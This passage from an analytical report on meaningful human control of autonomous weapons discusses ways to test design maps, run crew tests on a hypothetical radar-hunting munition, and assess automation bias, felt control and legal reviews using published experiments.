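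The two failures show that the statement needs conditions. A narrower version might be that if nobody knows the target's position at launch, and no cable is possible, a ban on transmission leaves the choice of target to software. But a munition that only receives, and gets its target from a scout elsewhere, would be a counterexample to this version too. The statement may still describe a tendency, but an engineer shouldn't treat it as a law.

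Goalkeeper's autonomy comes from the speed of incoming missiles and has nothing to do with hiding. Speed is not among the common constructs, so a map built from those alone would be missing the line's starting point.

A case can also fit the prediction for the wrong reason. The drones in Ukraine that lacked antennas for remote control apparently used software to choose objects, as the line predicts. But their makers may have left out the radio link because the enemy could jam it, in which case concealment had little to do with the decision. A researcher would need design documents or an interview with the designers to tell which explanation is right. Researchers should also choose the systems before looking at the outcome, and the person who judges how autonomous each one is should not know the prediction. The five systems in the table meet neither condition, so they illustrate the method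 but do not test the prediction.

The prediction to test for the line from autonomy to situation awareness is that the operator of a more autonomous weapon can make good moral decisions with less live information. Accident reports could provide evidence against this if they describe cases in which a highly autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target, its supervisor still had time to stop it, and a better picture of the situation would have revealed the mistake.

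Air defence is a good place to look for evidence. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) mention extensive research from before 2012 on automation in air defence and uncrewed vehicles. For each accident, investigators would have to reconstruct what the crew could see, what they believed and how many seconds they had. If the crew had a clear picture and trusted the machine anyway, the accident is better evidence about trust than about awareness. Accidents are a biased sample, because public reports rarely cover crews who prevented a wrong attack. Investigators would need to compare them with training exercises and near misses.

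The order of the layers can also be tested. The map shows the operator's awareness as a consequence of autonomy, but an armed force with too few people to watch screens may order more autonomous weapons for that reason. Limited awareness would then be a cause of autonomy. Dated records of a weapons project could show which decision came first. Kwik's framework is easier to test in this respect because *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* links its elements in a causal and chronological order that follows the military targeting process.

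Studying all 54 possible lines between neighbouring layers in this way would be expensive. A team could first ask ten engineers who have never seen the map to judge, for each possible line separately, whether the first variable affects the second and whether it raises or lowers it. Lines on which the engineers disagree, or which they add to the published map, would be the best candidates for case studies. Agreement among the engineers wouldn't prove a line correct, since they may all have learned the same rule of thumb.

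### Giving the map to some teams and not to others

Even a correct map may be useless if engineers already know what it contains. A controlled comparison would test this. The organisers would recruit teams of three or four engineers, give them all the same brief and the same afternoon to work on it, and randomly choose which teams get the map. The brief could be the radar munition that has to hide for two hours.

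A third group should get the same 15 variables as a plain list. If the list works as well as the map, the layers and lines add nothing. Each team should design only once, because people who have seen the map would remember it on a second attempt.

The organisers could hide ten conflicts in the brief and count how many each team notices. For example, the brief might require both radio silence and the ability to abort in the last 30 seconds based on the munition's own video. They could also record how many different designs a team considers and how late it discovers a problem that forces it to start again. A lawyer, an officer and an engineer could then judge the finished designs without knowing which teams had the map.

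The marking scheme must not come from the map, or teams that have the map will score well just by working through its headings. At least some hidden conflicts should concern variables the map seems to lack, such as search area. The map might help teams find the conflicts it covers while making them less likely to look for others. A single count of all ten conflicts could hide this effect.

Such a trial would need many teams. Suppose that the number of conflicts found varies between teams with a standard deviation of σ = 2, and that the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ conflicts at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs roughly

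n = 16σ² / δ²

teams. For a difference of three conflicts, that is about 7 teams per group. For a difference of 1.5, it is about 28, which with three groups and three people per team means some 250 engineers. A trial with a handful of teams could therefore detect only a large benefit, and a null result from it would mean little. Engineering students would be easier to recruit, but the map might help them more than it helps people who have built weapons before.

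Research on related methods offers little guidance on what to expect. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an experiment that compared morphological charts of different proportions. It can show what shape a chart should have, but not whether designers need one. Hassenzahl and Wessler found repertory grids useful for gathering information about prototypes, but that does not show that the final product improved. In their earlier chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues cautiously conclude from experience, without a comparison group, that iterative design "may bring forward solutions" that combine human control with military effectiveness.

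A smaller trial could test the map's other purpose, helping people from different disciplines understand one another. Mixed teams of engineers, lawyers and officers, some with the map and some without, would discuss a requirement such as "the crew must be able to abort". Each member would then decide privately whether each of six described weapons satisfies it. If teammates with the map agreed more often than those without it, the shared vocabulary would have been useful, even if the resulting designs were no better.

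To compare the designs themselves, the organisers would eventually have to simulate them and have operators try the simulations. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* says the organisation has a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. If outsiders could use that test, it would provide a score that doesn't depend on the judges' opinion of a drawing.

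## Testing whether a design keeps people in control

A design team can have a sound map and set every variable sensibly but still build a weapon that its crew can't control, because the screen is confusing, information arrives too late, or the operator has stopped paying attention. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues similarly say that their team design patterns support human control but don't guarantee it. The design team therefore has to observe people using the system or a simulation of it.

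### From a requirement to a test

To test a requirement such as "the operator needs enough situation awareness to abort", a team has to give it a measure, a scenario and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. For the radar-hunting munition, with invented thresholds, the tests might look like this:

| Derived requirement | Scenario | Measure | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a two-way link, the operator recognises a reason to abort | After 110 quiet minutes, a picture shows the radar with a bus beside it | Whether the operator aborts within ten seconds | At least 95% of runs |
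| Without a link, the crew foresees what could make an attack wrong | The crew plans a two-hour search from photographs that are an hour old | How many of ten changes, listed by independent experts, the crew names before launch | At least nine |
| The crew understands the munition | The crew reads about ten situations, such as a second radar with a similar signal | How many of the munition's responses the crew predicts correctly | All ten |

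The scenario matters as much as the threshold. Almost any operator will notice the bus if it appears after only five minutes. If every picture shows a bus, operators will learn to abort without looking. Some runs should therefore show an empty road, and the tester should also count unnecessary aborts.

Testing against a 95% threshold also requires many runs. If operators failed 5% of the time, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. By the same 5% cutoff, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% after eight flawless runs. At two hours each, 59 runs take 118 hours, so testers will be tempted to shorten the wait in each run, but the wait is what makes the task hard.

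A team running the other two tests, for anticipatory awareness and system understanding, still has to invent much of its own method. In their paper on control patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues describe situation awareness as relatively well understood but these two states as much less so, and they call for research on how to assess interfaces that support them.

### Three measures of control

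For laboratory trials, the 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues proposes three measures:

- **Experienced control** is how far the people in the team feel in control. Researchers can find out with questionnaires and interviews.
- **Moral ability** is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and understand the moral implications. People who exercise control beforehand must instead be able to predict the moral context accurately enough.
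- **Values evaluation** is whether the team's behaviour agrees with its members' moral values. Researchers can ask the members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

The chapter gives no thresholds for these measures, and a bad design could do well on each. An operator with an abort button may feel in control even if the signal reaches the weapon only after impact. Another operator may have the training, the time and a clear understanding of the situation, but approve every target without checking it. Members of a unit that hates its enemy may consider an unlawful strike appropriate.

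Testers using an older version of the list would have caught the last of these. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) had no measure of moral ability but included compliance with documented guidelines, such as rules of engagement. An outsider can check compliance against the written guidelines without relying on the team's opinion of itself. A tester could reasonably use all four measures.

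### Eight soldiers and their robots

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out parts of this approach in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town in the fictional country of Maresland, where there had been an explosion in a residential building. In the scenario, one team searches for and rescues victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots.

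The robots carried cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, but no weapons, because the ministry did not envisage arming them. The researchers gave them the autonomy they expected real robots to have in about eight years. They wanted to examine five situations: a robot working within sight, working out of sight, searching a house partly by itself, helping to sort casualties by urgency, and losing its network connection.

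Several soldiers said that human control was important but shouldn't add to their workload, for instance by requiring them to approve many of a robot's actions. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit communication and suggested making more decisions beforehand. Soldiers also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and they found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was friendly. These wishes conflict, because knowing more about a robot normally requires more communication. A display of each robot's position and current task might satisfy both, because it would inform soldiers without requiring them to approve anything.

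The soldiers returned a week later for a workshop on values. They went through the scenario again and said what mattered to them about the mission, the robots and working with them. They weighed civilians' safety against their own and speed against care, though one would always have put care first. They wanted robots only as assistants and thought human judgement was still critical for sorting casualties. One objection was that a robot's camera, 70 cm above the ground, could miss a victim whom a standing person would see from 180 cm. They expected trust in the robots to build slowly and be lost quickly, and they wanted training in which people and robots could adapt to each other.

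They also pointed out that an unarmed robot can't arrest anyone, and that an enemy who spots one knows soldiers are coming. They doubted that robots would be quiet enough for covert work within eight years. In response, the researchers considered a rule against using robots on missions that require silence, but this would apparently rule out the intelligence team in their own scenario.

The trial was a productive way to find requirements before anyone had built much. It was a weak test of control, because the chapter reports remarks but no scores or comparison between designs. It also mentions no planted error for the soldiers to catch, so their comments show what information they lacked but not whether they would have made good decisions with it. The workshop identified the soldiers' values, but the chapter doesn't report whether the soldiers thought the team's simulated decisions had respected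 those values.

### Feeling in control

The medical experiment by van der Waa and colleagues examined felt control more closely. Seven health professionals sorted patients in a simulated pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each round had 16 patients. After a round alone, the participants worked with software in three arrangements, always in the same order:

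- **Advice:** The software recommended a decision, and the person made it.
- **Shared work:** The software kept routine patients and gave the morally difficult ones to the person, who could change this division.
- **Supervision:** The software made every decision by rules based on the person's answers to a questionnaire. The person could watch but not intervene.

Participants felt most in control when the software advised them and least when they supervised it. Yet their answers to the questionnaire had given them considerable influence. The software scored patients 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms, and sent those with at least 2.5 points to intensive care. Each of four answers, about age, profession, gender and family, could add or subtract 0.25 points. If a participant had stated two preferences and a patient with average symptoms matched both, the score rose from 2 to 2.5,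 enough for intensive care instead of a ward. No participant experienced this as control. Making more decisions beforehand, as suggested after the soldiers' trial, could therefore make people feel less in control even if it worked.

In the advice round, participants had the opposite illusion. They felt firmly in charge, but many changed their minds when the software's advice differed from their decision. They assumed it reflected what doctors generally decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best." But the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the patients as if beds were unlimited.

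In the shared round, all participants valued being able to overrule the software, but most struggled to keep track of what it was doing. Two left patients with the software without reading its reasons because reading took too long. In the supervision round, one participant said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, all participants still called the explanations useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that over-trust added to the time pressure. If so, over-trust contributed to participants not reading the explanations that were meant to prevent it.

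A sample of seven is too small to show how common any of this is. Because the order was fixed, supervision always came last, when participants had the most practice and were perhaps the most tired. The researchers also report no independent check of whether the decisions followed the guidelines. Still, the experiment shows that people can score high on experienced control when a machine is steering them and low when it is following their instructions.

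### When the machine is wrong

Moral ability depends on people using the time and information they have. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, can stop them from doing so. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from an identical experiment in 2022. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

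Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers measured bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
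| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows seem to differ mainly because their error rates are calculated from different totals. The cadets' 516 trials are about equal to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in the trials where they could have made one, a rate of about 8%.

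The same arithmetic casts doubt on the third row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, or unjustified distrust of a machine. The 229 trials in that row would be almost 90% of those with correct advice. Cadets who got 77% right in practice can hardly have rejected that much good advice. In most of these trials, the cadet had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The figure is therefore a poor measure of distrust and weak support for the paper's conclusion that training which reduces over-reliance does not change aversion.

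The cadets' advantage when the advice was wrong is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The public did barely better than chance when practicing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of training in the average military.

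Real crews might do worse than 8% for several reasons. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a weapon may show its recommendation first. Half the advice was wrong, which should have made participants suspicious. A 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so people supervising a more accurate system can be worse at catching its remaining errors. The survey also took about 12 minutes, not two hours. On the other hand, cadets might take more care in a real attack, when lives depend on their answers.

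The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The radar hunter's operator faces this danger, because the munition won't alert the operator to the bus. Testing individuals also can't reveal faults in the orders they receive. If procedures require staff to accept the software's recommendations, even a sceptical operator may comply. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, therefore recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes. Brief training may not be enough, since Horowitz and Kahn's original results resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident.

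Crews can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. A fair test therefore needs runs in which the operator's instinct wrongly contradicts the machine.

A correct decision can come from luck. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but real civilians happen to be walking past. If she holds her fire, she does the right thing, but she would have done the same if the street were empty. A tester who counts good outcomes would pass her. Repeating the scenario with real civilians and a feed that shows none would show whether she, or the system around her, has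 any other way of detecting them.

### Values that move with the advice

The values measure assumes that the team members' values stay independent of the machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person. They then faced an imaginary war with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving all the civilians would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million.

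After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for cadets advised by a robot (20 of 41) as for those advised by a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. In the end, 16 of the 30 returned to their first answer and 14 ended with a different one. No group answered three times without advice, so some of these changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to the advice. The dilemma was also far removed from any decision a junior officer makes.

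If a weapon's recommendations can shift a crew's moral judgement, the crew may approve of a strike afterwards because of that influence. Testers could record the crew's judgements about similar cases before the crew first uses the system, and also ask people who have never worked with it to judge the decisions. Some of those judges should represent civilians, because otherwise the test would include only the views of people on the firing side.

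### What junior officers want to know

Galliott and Wyatt studied how design choices could help or hinder junior officers' control of autonomous systems. They found that trusted use would depend less on ease of use or officers' feelings about such weapons than on whether the systems made decisions in a robust, transparent and reliable way and whether operators could monitor them meaningfully.

The design factors in the study included ways to find out:

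- who authorised the robot's actions
- what the robot plans to do
- how much risk it will take in targeting decisions
- whether it has understood a command
- how confident it is in the decisions behind its actions

Designers can build and test all of these. For example, a tester could give the robot an ambiguous order and see whether its confirmation helps the officer notice the misunderstanding before launch. But officers who want a feature may not use it under pressure, just as explanations went unread in the medical experiment. Five more things to read would also add to the workload that the Dutch soldiers wanted to avoid.

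### What official checks can establish

The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Verification checks whether the system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what it is meant to do. Developmental tests help engineers find faults, while in operational tests typical users operate the weapon.

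These tests can show that a munition disarms itself after two hours or that an abort command arrives in time, but not that the level of human judgment is "appropriate", because the directive sets no scale for it. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in its performance. A weapon could meet both criteria even if its crew approved every strike without thinking. The US delegation to the Geneva talks acknowledged that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. Operational testers could check for reflexive approval by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and recording how many of the wrong ones the crew approves.

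The legal check comes from Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body has to approve the result.

No general treaty rule requires meaningful human control by name, so lawyers reviewing a weapon can consider it only indirectly, for instance by asking whether the crew can direct the weapon at military targets. A lawyer might find the radar hunter lawful if crews keep it within 26 km² of open country and two hours of their last check. Testing can show whether tired crews in a hurry will keep to those limits, but a lawyer who reviews the weapon before the tests has to assume an answer. Devitt wants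 to make such reviews more systematic by asking what the people and the machine know, and what justifies their beliefs. The crew tests would provide some of the evidence needed to answer those questions.

### After a software update

After changing a system, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything. The 2012 directive requires these tests for changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features still work. A computer can rerun thousands of software tests overnight, but only people can repeat 118 hours of vigilance, so a team has to decide which crew tests an update affects.

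If the update changes how the radar hunter matches signals, the crew should again predict what it will attack. If the update shortens the final approach, the abort test needs repeating. Even an update that only makes the munition more accurate could require a new test with wrong recommendations, because operators tend to check a machine less when it is reliable.

Small changes also add up. Suppose ten updates each shorten the operator's ten seconds by 3%, a change nobody considers worth a new trial. The operator then has 10 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 seconds. The team should compare each release with the last version that crews tested rather than with the release before it.

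A weapon that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to test. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe analysing how people and learning machines adapt to each other over time as a "wicked problem". The simplest solution is to freeze the software between tests, but it then improves more slowly, and the crew's behaviour can still change. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to predict a system better as they get to know it, but people can also stop checking it after months without an error. Crews therefore need periodic retesting even if the software hasn't changed.
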